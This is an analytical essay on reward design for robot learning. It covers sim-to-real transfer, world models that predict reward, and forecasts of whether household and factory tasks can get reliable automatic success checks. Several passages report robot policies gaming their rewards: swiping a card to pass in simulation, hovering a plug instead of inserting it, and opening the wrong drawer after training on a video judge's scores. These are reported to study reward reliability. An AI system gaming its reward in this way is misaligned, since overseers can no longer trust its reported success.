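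The training used a version of GRPO, with eight attempts per group, all starting from an identical state. Restoring a state exactly takes almost no effort in a simulator but is practically impossible in a real room. The program dropped groups in which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, since they provide no training signal for GRPO.

The same training raised the success rate of a policy trained on only 5,000 demonstrations from 40% to a peak of just 42%. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that too many groups contained only failures. If the policy had a 40% chance of success in every scene, fewer than 2% of groups would be all successes or all failures, so their explanation works only if the policy nearly always failed in some scenes and did well in others.

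Two design changes show how hard it is to predict transfer from simulation to a real robot. An imitation policy with a different image-processing network succeeded in 42% of simulated attempts but in none of 10 real ones. When the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes in position, it succeeded in 45% of simulated attempts and again in none of 10 real ones. Yet Yu and colleagues report that absolute positions transferred better on their robot. A choice that works on one robot may therefore fail on another, and only real trials can show whether it does.

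Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy*, trained a humanoid entirely in simulation to open doors, and it finished up to 31.7% faster than people steering the same robot. Tyson, in *Autonomous 5-ton John Deere skid-steer loader trained to perform acrobatic maneuvers*, describes a loader that learned in simulation to balance on two wheels, which would have been impractical to learn by trial and error on the real five-ton machine.

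### Simulation or hardware?

In November 2026, roboticist Kyle Vedder argued in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the path of language models. Language models began by imitating text, which rewarded confident guessing. Reinforcement learning then made them more reliable by scoring whole attempts on their outcome, and it now takes up most of their training compute. Robot policies are still mostly imitators and also have reliability problems. Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is good enough, so robots will need to practise with a reward. Vedder is highly confident that they will do this in traditional physics simulators that recreate real scenes.

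FetchMan supports part of this, since adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping but practice with a reward did help. But its demonstrations came from a program that used information the policy never received, so the benefit of human demonstrations might not level off in the same way. The comparison with language models is also imperfect, because a program that passes its tests in training is the same program afterwards, whereas a simulated drawer only approximates a real one.

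*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay about AI training in general, gives a better reason to expect simulation to win. It argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many copies of an AI can attempt it in parallel from the same replayable state. In its example, online shopping, success is easy to check, but a shop would block a thousand programs practising on its checkout page. A robot task such as opening a drawer is even less grindable in the real world, but in simulation it is about as grindable as a coding task.

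One advantage of training on hardware is that the physics is correct by definition. A team that wants its robot to handle a new squishy toy can buy one, but simulating the toy requires a model of how it deforms. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, points out that it takes a lot of labour to build a simulation that captures the properties on which success depends. USC RASC's *From generalists to specialists* argues that practice on site also lets a robot adapt to the place where it will work. A robot that is already useful can also collect training data while it earns money, as Humanoid's factory robots might. But a robot needs a lot of data before it becomes useful, which Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls a chicken-and-egg problem in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

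AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that on hardware somebody has to supply the resets, state and reward. Simulations are quickly becoming less work to build. In November 2026, Einsia AI (2026) released 10,807 simulated tasks that coding agents had built from videos of real robots, each with a program that checks for success. A separate agent rejected scenes in which objects passed through each other or the program accepted a failure. Training on these tasks raised one model's success on 500 new simulated tasks from 0.8% to 21.2%. These results suggest that the shortage of scenes and success checks is temporary. They are weaker evidence that the simulated physics matches the real world, because the 500 test tasks were simulated too.

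Vedder's bet looks good for rigid objects. For other tasks it depends on the physics, and many teams will probably mix the two approaches, as SCORE does by using real demonstrations to restrict simulated practice.

### Friction, soft objects, liquids and wear

Simulation works well for walking because "the floor doesn't do anything," according to a robotics executive quoted in Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. A hammer is harder to simulate because it shifts in the hand at every blow. The article also lists ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine as objects that nobody can yet simulate well enough to train on.

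These effects matter for the reward when they decide whether the attempt succeeds:

| Effect | Simulated success is probably a good guide | Simulated success may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Walking on a firm floor | Sliding a bank card off a shelf to grip it |
| Soft objects | Lifting a rigid bowl | Folding a damp towel |
| Liquids | Moving a sealed bottle | Carrying a full glass quickly |
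| Wear | A short test with new parts | Months of work with the same gripper pads |

In one real case, unrestricted practice in Yu and colleagues' simulator produced a policy that swiped a bank card off a shelf. The policy succeeded 68% of the time in simulation but failed all 10 real trials.

Fitting the simulator to real measurements helps but may not be enough. Researchers at MIT had AI agents design small robots for an obstacle course, then built 135 designs that had passed in simulation. The Russian news article *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий* (2026) reports that only 66% passed in reality, even though the team had tuned the simulator with measurements and video. Tyres slipped, joined parts separated and gears disengaged. When the agents could watch videos of the failures and revise both the robots and the simulator, success on the two easier levels rose from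 73% to 93%.

A more detailed simulator isn't always better. *Reticulating Splines*, a post from a graduate course on control, says that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, and cites a driving study in which a crude model worked as well as a more accurate one. A practical test is to replay the commands from some real attempts in the simulator and count how often the simulated and real outcomes agree. Used as a success check, the simulator can give false positives, so a team should repeat the test after training.

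### World models that predict the reward

A learned world model replaces a simulator's hand-written physics with a neural network. It takes a camera image and a series of planned movements and predicts the video that would follow. In principle, it could learn how a towel behaves from recordings, without anybody writing equations for cloth.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop* (not the RoboFolDeX team), built one that predicts the reward as well. They first trained it on 35,000 simulated recordings, then adapted it to each new task with up to 100 labelled attempts, about half of them successes and half near misses. Training minimised two errors together:

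total error = video error + λ × sum of (predicted reward − labelled reward)²

Here λ is a weight. To train a robot policy, the team gave the world model one real image. The policy chose 24 movements, the model predicted 24 frames and their rewards, and the policy chose its next movements based on those frames. An attempt counted as a success if the predicted reward passed a threshold. No real robot moved during this training, which took 25 to 35 hours per task.

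The predicted video showed the right outcome in 90% of real-world test cases when the model was trained on the near misses, and in 54% when it wasn't. A model trained on few failures tends to show the gripper picking up a cup that the real gripper would have missed.

Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, did without success labels in this step. Their policy produces both a video of the task going well and a set of movements. A second, fixed world model then predicts what those movements would really do. The reward compares the two:

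reward = −a × (difference between the two videos) − b × (difference between the last frame and a photo of the goal)

The differences are in pixels, a and b are weights, and the second term applies only at the end. On four real tasks, including closing a laptop and nesting cups, average success rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. So a reward that doesn't measure success can still be useful. But pixel similarity can also reward failure. When Schoettler and colleagues used it as the reward, their robot learned to hold a plug in front of the socket instead of inserting it.

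### Why a predicted reward is not ground truth

A simulator's reward program reads the simulator's actual state, while a world model can only predict how the scene would look and whether it would count as success. Liu and colleagues compared the predicted reward with the true outcome for 50 recorded attempts on each of eight tasks. The prediction was right 76% to 94% of the time, and 78% of the time for pushing a cube on the real robot. If half of those cube-pushing attempts succeeded, Youden's index would be 0.56.

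The reward and the video also come from the same internal representation. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper will catch the cup, it will probably predict the reward for catching it too, so agreement between the video and the reward is weak evidence that either is right.

Errors build up within an attempt because each prediction starts from the last one. If each block of 24 frames has a 98% chance of being right in everything that matters, and the errors are independent, a 10-block task comes out right 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time and a 15-block task 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that the video degraded badly after about 300 frames, or 12 to 13 blocks, and left longer tasks for future work.

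Errors also grow over the course of training, because the policy starts to make movements that are missing from the model's data. In the cube task, the first round of practice taught the robot to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, since the model predicted this movement badly. The team ran the new policy on the real robot, added those attempts to the model's training data and practised again from the original policy:

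| Task | Before practice | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Pushing a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each figure comes from 30 real trials. The second round helped because someone had measured real outcomes between the rounds, so this method reduces the need for real-world reward without removing it. Qiao and colleagues keep both of their video models fixed, so training the policy can't change how it is scored. But a fixed model can't be corrected when it is wrong, and the policy can still find movements whose results the model predicts wrongly.

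### What simulation changes in a forecast

If a simulator reproduces the physics that decides success, a task can have a ground-truth reward in training even if no sensor could supply one in a real kitchen. The forecaster then has to judge whether the simulation is accurate enough, rather than whether someone can check tens of thousands of real attempts. A simulator helps most with tasks where success is easy to define but hard to measure on site, such as putting a plate in a particular slot of a rack. It helps much less with neat folding, as the errors in the ClothDojo score showed.

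The team still has to measure success on the real robot before anyone can rely on the policy. FetchMan's 22 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 54% to 88%. By the earlier audit rule, showing that a policy fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 real trials without a failure. Because the check is needed for only about 300 trials, it can be much slower and more expensive per trial than a training reward. A person can tug every cable, start every computer or wait a day for the glue to set.

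## Estimating the probability that a task can be given a reliable reward

After working through a task's success condition, sensors, error rates and trial budget, a forecaster still has to turn them into a probability. The first step is to word the question so that people can later agree on whether the forecast came true, because otherwise the probability means little.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

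By 31 December 2028, will an automatic check of whether a robot has opened a drawer in an unfamiliar home pass an independent audit on these terms?

- Task: the robot opens a named drawer by at least 20 cm. Five seconds after it lets go, the drawer is still open that far, the cabinet has moved less than 2 cm, and no other drawer has moved more than 2 cm.
- Places: 30 occupied homes that the team didn't use to develop the policy or the check, with at least three drawers in each.
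- Instruments: only sensors on the robot. Nobody may attach anything to the furniture or judge the practice attempts.
- Use in training: the check supplied the reward, and practice raised the true success rate by at least 10 percentage points.
- Error limits: the check accepts at most 5% of failures and rejects at most 10% of successes. The 5% limit also applies separately to any kind of failure with at least 50 cases, such as opening the wrong drawer.
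- Audit: two people measure the drawers by hand, without knowing the check's verdict or which policy was running. They cover at least 300 failures and 300 successes by the trained policy. The question's sponsor pays.
- Resolution: yes if at least one team passes by the date. Otherwise no, even if no team enters.

The limits apply to the measured error rates, so a check that accepts 15 of 300 failures passes. If the question required 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the check could accept at most 8. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the audit needs about 3,000 attempts to produce 300 failures, or 100 in each home. Without a sponsor, the forecast would mostly be about whether anyone wants to pay for the audit.

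A loosely worded question such as "Will robots have a reliable reward for opening drawers by 2028?" could be resolved as yes today, based on one laboratory drawer with a person watching, or as no in 2028, because the best check still fails in some kitchens.

The forecasting site Manifold has a market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, with more careful criteria than most. The robot must do at least five kinds of chore, fail no more than 5% of the time, and take no more than five times as long as a person. A failure is any error that needs human intervention to fix. But the criteria set no minimum number of homes or attempts. A robot that completed 20 chores out of 20 would seem to meet the limit, although its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The market's creator will settle doubtful cases at their discretion. In the comments, traders disagree about whether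 the robot has to be on sale, since the criteria mention satisfied users but not customers.

### Breaking the question into four parts

For the drawer question to resolve as yes, four things have to happen:

- A: somebody can state the success condition clearly enough for two people to apply it the same way.
- B: a check meets the error limits on the starting policy's attempts.
- C: the same check still meets them after a policy has trained on it.
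- D: a team fits enough trials and the audit into its time and budget.

The probability of all four is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier ones came true:

P(yes) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

All the probabilities in this section are the author's estimates as of December 2026, except where the text names another forecaster. For the drawers they are:

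P(yes) = 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 22%

The first factor is high because the condition consists of a few distances. The second is much lower because the check has to work in 30 homes with no sensor on the drawer. The third reflects results like those in *CRITICHACK*, where training on a video judge's scores made a robot open the wrong drawer more often. The last accounts for how slow it is to reset drawers in other people's homes.

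Moving the first factor by a few points and the others by 10 points each, all up or all down, gives estimates from about 12% to 36%. This range represents the author's belief better than 22% does.

### Why the factors aren't independent

It is tempting to estimate each factor on its own and multiply. This can be badly wrong, because the same facts about the world affect several factors at once. Suppose there is an even chance that a robot's onboard sensors are good enough to follow a drawer in an ordinary home:

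| | Sensors good enough | Sensors not good enough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check meets the limits | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Check survives training | 70% | 15% | 42.5% |
| Trials and audit get done | 72% | 28% | 50% |

Good sensors help with the last row too, since they let the robot notice a failed reset, and a team is more likely to enter an audit that it expects to pass. Multiplying the averages, with 0.95 for the first factor, gives 11%. Working out each case separately and then averaging gives the right answer:

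0.95 × (0.5 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.28) ≈ 22%

Calculating the probability as if the steps were independent gives a result that is too low by half. A check that meets the limits is evidence that the sensors are good, which makes the later steps more likely to succeed.

Dependence between the steps can also make the estimate too high if a forecaster multiplies the probabilities as though they were independent. Suppose a glued joint must last a year. Waiting a year and then pulling on the joint is an extremely accurate check, while photographing the glue fits any trial budget. If the forecaster combines the accuracy of the first check with the speed of the second, the product will be high, even though no single check has both properties. It is safest to name one specific check and use it for all four steps of the estimate.

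Splitting a forecast into more steps also tends to lower it. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, and people rarely give a step 99% even when that would be accurate. If the product is far below the success rate of similar projects, some of the estimates are probably too low.

### What each change of wording does

The same four factors show how much the terms of the drawer question matter.

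| Version of the question | Factors | Author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.70 | 22% |
| The audit uses the starting policy's attempts | 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.70 | 37% |
| Every drawer may have a position sensor | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60 | 46% |
| One unfamiliar home instead of 30 | 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.85 | 51% |
| A person may judge every attempt | 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.70 | 61% |

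Allowing sensors on the drawers nearly removes the measurement problem, but somebody has to fit them in every home, so the last factor falls.

### Forecasts for five tasks

The next table applies the method to five tasks, with the same date, error limits and audit. The factors are in the order A, B, C, D.

| Task | Factors | Author's estimate | Author's range | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
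| Inserting a connector on three unfamiliar factory lines, with a test circuit | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 | 81% | 70–90% | Whether a factory allows the audit |
| Opening drawers in 30 unfamiliar homes | 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.70 | 22% | 12–36% | Onboard sensing of the right drawer |
| Folding laundry to the taste of each of 30 owners | 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.70 | 6% | 2–12% | Whether owners are consistent |
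| Delivering a parcel over 1 km outdoors | 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.85 | 43% | 30–60% | How much the condition says about the journey |
| Gluing a joint that must last a year | 0.98 × 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 7% | 2–15% | The wait for results |

#### Connectors

The connector forecast is high because the instrument already exists. Robots are also getting good at the task. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, cite a system that inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. They also report that the Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for connectors on flexible cables. These policy success rates don't show how accurately anyone checked the insertions.

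The audit takes longer when the policy rarely fails. At a 99% success rate, collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 insertions, or 225 hours at 27 seconds each. A factory line could do that in ten days, but its owner may see no reason to publish the result.

A task can have a reliable reward long before a robot can do it. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a cramped PC case, but success is easy to check by seeing whether the computer starts.

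#### Laundry

For laundry, each owner would rate up to 100 folds, and the check would have to predict the owner's verdict on new ones. The owner's inconsistency alone might use up the whole error limit. Suppose half the folds suit the owner's taste, and the owner gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time through inattention or mood. Then 5% of the folds the owner rejects are actually good. A check that matched the owner's taste perfectly would accept these, so the audit would show a false positive rate of 5%, leaving no room for errors by the check. If asked to rate the same folds again, this owner would contradict about one in ten of their earlier verdicts, which is easy to test before building anything.

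A shared written standard would raise the forecast a lot. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. I would put the probability of a reliable reward for that task at about 70%, because the towels are uniform and someone already inspects them.

#### Delivery

The delivery robot must bring the parcel to the right address without hitting anything, entering the road away from a crossing, or blocking the pavement for more than 30 seconds. If it only had to bring the parcel to the right address, the estimated probability that the task can be given a reliable reward would be about 80%.

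The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that food delivery robots still involve at least three people per delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. Brooks is criticizing the robots' lack of autonomy, but these people also make the reward easier to build. For example, a switch on the lid can record that the customer took the food. It is still hard to detect when a robot bumps into something gently or blocks a wheelchair.

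#### The glued joint

A year-long test leaves almost no time before the deadline. The audited joints have to exist by the end of 2027, so a team that starts in January 2027 has less than a year to build a check and train a policy. The check would have to be an early measurement, such as the shape of the glue bead or the strength of a sample joint after accelerated ageing with heat and moisture. The team would learn whether it predicted the right outcome only at the end, too late for a second attempt.

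With a deadline of 2035, the author's estimate would be about 35%. The team would have several chances to correct its early measurement, though the glue and the robot would be the same.

### Reference classes and trends

A product of guesses needs comparison with what has happened to similar things. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. For the drawer question, each of these classes is defensible:

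| Reference class | Record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that a team built for one task in its own laboratory | Most became good enough to train on, often after some tuning | 80% or more |
| All the tasks that Rivière and Denain rated | 4 of 14 in pilot or full commercial use | About 31% |
| Their household tasks | 0 of 6 | About 12% |
| Video judges on unfamiliar robots | RoboJev's two error rates averaged 21.8%, and the limits here average 7.5% | Under 10%, unless judges improve |

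The two middle estimates use a standard correction for small samples, which adds one success and one failure to each record, so 4 of 14 becomes 5 of 16, and 0 of 6 becomes 1 of 8.

None of these classes fits well. Rivière and Denain rated what robots can do, not whether anyone can check that they did it. Their survey does show that results seldom carry over to new places. They call this the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers without a demonstration. Their two household exceptions are tidying bedrooms and folding laundry, which Physical Intelligence has shown in unfamiliar homes.

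The author gives the household class more weight than the laboratory class because the question is about unfamiliar homes. But the question requires only one team to succeed at one movement, which is much less than building a robot that does a whole chore. An estimate somewhat above 12% therefore seems reasonable.

Rivière and Denain argue that robot navigation is ahead of manipulation because small position errors rarely matter, there are no contact forces to manage, and simulated practice transfers better. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Checking whether the robot succeeded is also easier in navigation, for much the same reasons. This is one reason the estimated probability of a reliable reward is higher for delivery tasks than for drawer tasks.

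The estimate depends as much on the assumed rate of progress as on the class. If the best judge's error halves every year from RoboJev's level in October 2026, it will be about 4.7% by the end of 2028, well within the limits. If it halves every two years, it will be about 10%, which is too high. Nobody has yet run the same test on judges from several years, so we don't know which rate is closer to the truth.

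### What other forecasters expect

No public forecasting question seems to ask whether a robot task will have a reliable reward. Several forecasts come close enough to be useful.

#### Humanoid's training curve

Humanoid aims for 99.9% success and says it sees a way to reach it. Its argument for KinetIQ Ascend rests on a graph of success at the same task in simulation and on a real robot. The simulated curve reaches 100%, and the real curve has followed it closely so far. The company concludes that it needs only more robot time and computing power to reach full reliability.

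Two robots can have similar failure rates early in training and very different ones later. Suppose both start with a 20% failure rate, and practice halves the avoidable failures every day. All of the first robot's failures are avoidable, but the second has a 1% failure rate that practice can't remove, perhaps because of a worn part. After three days they fail 2.5% and 3.4% of the time, which would be hard to tell apart on a noisy graph. After eight days, the first fails in 0.08% of attempts and the second in 1.1%.

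The graph also shows the reward, which Humanoid treats as essentially the success rate. The curve would rise towards 100% even if the policy had learned to pass the check without doing the task. The forecast therefore assumes that the reward is reliable and can't be used as evidence that it is. Humanoid calls reward design one of the bottlenecks in extending this kind of training to every task.

#### Brooks on missing touch data

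Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), predicts that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He says machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models built on older technologies, such as telephones, cameras and writing, that captured and stored the signal so that people could use it somewhere else. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch, he argues, so companies that train robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data.

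To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

This is good evidence that touch helps a robot do a task. It is weaker evidence that touch helps with checking whether the task succeeded, because a camera can easily show whether the match is lit. Missing touch data should lower the estimated probability of a reliable reward mainly when a camera can't show the result, such as whether a screw is tight or a plug will resist a tug.

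There is also some evidence against the broader argument. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months without force sensors, which Holson had thought were necessary for using a key and spreading peanut butter. Cameras on the robot's wrists apparently let it judge force from how much the knife and the bread bend.

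However, Rivière and Denain put the average reliability on these challenges at around 52%, with no demonstration that the robot can use a key in other locks. A robot that succeeds half the time can start practising with a sparse reward, but it isn't reliable enough to be a product.

#### Levine's timeline

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), Patel pressed Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, for the year when a robot could run a household by itself. Levine eventually agreed that five years, or 2030, was a good median. He cares more about when useful robots will start to learn from their own work, which he hoped was only one or two years away.

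Levine argues that people who work alongside a robot want it to succeed, so they will correct it and tell it what went wrong. He adds that people can easily see when a T-shirt is badly folded, but may never notice when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. Mistakes with dishes or laundry also do little enough harm that a robot can learn from them, unlike mistakes in driving.

This argument is good when failures are obvious and someone in the home is paying attention. It is weaker for a robot that works while its owner is out, and very weak for a fold that is acceptable but not to the owner's taste. Levine also has a company to promote, although people with a stake in robots often know the most about them.

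#### Forecasting platforms

The probability of success before 2030 on Manifold's household robot market fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December 2025. Robots improved noticeably that year, so traders had evidently expected more progress or become stricter about the criteria.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a later date for a similar question. In late 2025, a page for *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) listed August 2032 as the estimate for a reliable household robot, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. If that range covers the middle half of the forecasts, as is usual on the site, these forecasters put the chance of success before 2030 at around 30%. The other group gave 49% to what sounds like the same event.

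The page's question asks when the public will be able to buy a robot that can change a baby's nappy safely and without help. Its 18 forecasters predicted July 2041. A larger group expected machines to match kindergarten children at building with LEGO by March 2027. Both tasks require dexterity, but mistakes with LEGO don't injure anyone. These dates also reflect price, safety and sales, which limits their use for forecasting rewards.

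In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki suggested that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026, a deadline that falls this month. That looks very unlikely, given how far success rates still fall on new objects and in new places. Rintamaki admitted that the tests for such a claim were primitive, so even if a robot had reached that level, it might have been hard to prove.

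### Have forecasts of robots been too cautious?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

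If this pattern held for robots, it would be a reason to raise every estimate in this section. But Todd's main examples are mathematics, programming and company revenue. Todd also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, so rapid progress in AI has not reached all parts of the economy equally fast.

The record for hardware is mixed. Holson was much too cautious about the 15 challenges and has since shortened his earliest estimate for home robots from 15 years to six. Brooks was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. But Holson notes that Waymo had cars driving on public roads in 2009, and people couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

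*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews Brooks's 2018 predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight. Brooks judges that they were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had found them pessimistic. This record deserves some weight, but many of the predictions were that something would happen no earlier than a certain year, and such a prediction stays correct however late the event is. Its success shows that progress wasn't faster than Brooks expected, but not that Brooks can tell a delay of two years from one of twenty.

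Brooks thinks people often wrongly assume that research, publicity and deployment all move at the same speed. The four factors can also be treated as moving at different speeds. Writing a checking program and judging a video are software problems, so Todd's finding probably applies to them. General AI models are already spreading into robotics. According to Vedder, GPT-6 Astra can do basic robot tasks without specific training. A forecaster who thinks 55% is too low given this progress could raise the second factor for drawers to 70%, which would raise the product of the four factors from 22% to 28%.

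The last factor should change much less. Coding agents can write reset programs and plan experiments, but somebody still has to find 30 households, bring in a robot and measure thousands of drawer openings. AI can't make a one-year test of a glued joint finish in a month, though it may help find a better early measurement.

Todd's rule for company leaders' forecasts gives a rough check on Levine's estimate. Multiplying his five years by one to three gives a household robot between 2030 and 2040, which is close to the Metaculus range. The rule comes from software, so for robots the later part of the 2030 to 2040 range deserves more weight.

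### What should change the estimates

A forecaster should decide in advance which news would matter and how much, since almost any robot video seems important on the day it appears. The simplest method uses odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. If a piece of evidence is four times as likely in a world where the answer will be yes, the odds rise fourfold:

0.22 / 0.78 ≈ 0.28, and 4 × 0.28 ≈ 1.13, which is a probability of about 53%

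For the drawer question, the author would use roughly these multipliers:

| Observation | Author's multiplier for the odds |
|---|---|
| An outside group tests a video judge in unfamiliar homes and finds both error rates within the limits | 4 |
| A robot maker publishes its check's error rates on a trained policy's attempts | 2 |
| Touch or depth sensors in the fingers become standard on commercial robots | 1.5 |
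| A company shows its robot opening drawers in one new kitchen | 1.1 |
| Most teams move their training rewards into simulators, as Vedder expects | 0.7 |
| Published audits show false positive rates doubling during training | 0.5 |
| By the end of 2027, no team has announced a test in many homes | 0.3 |

The kitchen video gets little weight because a company can choose the kitchen, tune the robot for it and film until an attempt works. A move to simulators would lower this forecast, but it wouldn't necessarily mean slower progress in robotics. Robots might learn to open drawers well from simulated rewards while fewer teams built checks for real homes.

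The multipliers also apply only to independent evidence. If three companies report good results with the same video judge on the same recordings, the second and third reports add little, so the forecaster shouldn't apply the multiplier three times.

The lists for the other tasks would be quite different. For connectors, the most useful news would be that a factory had agreed to an outside audit. For laundry, it would be the results of a study that showed owners the same folds twice, a few weeks apart. If the owners contradicted themselves on one fold in five, the author would lower the laundry forecast to about 1%, no matter how good the cameras had become.
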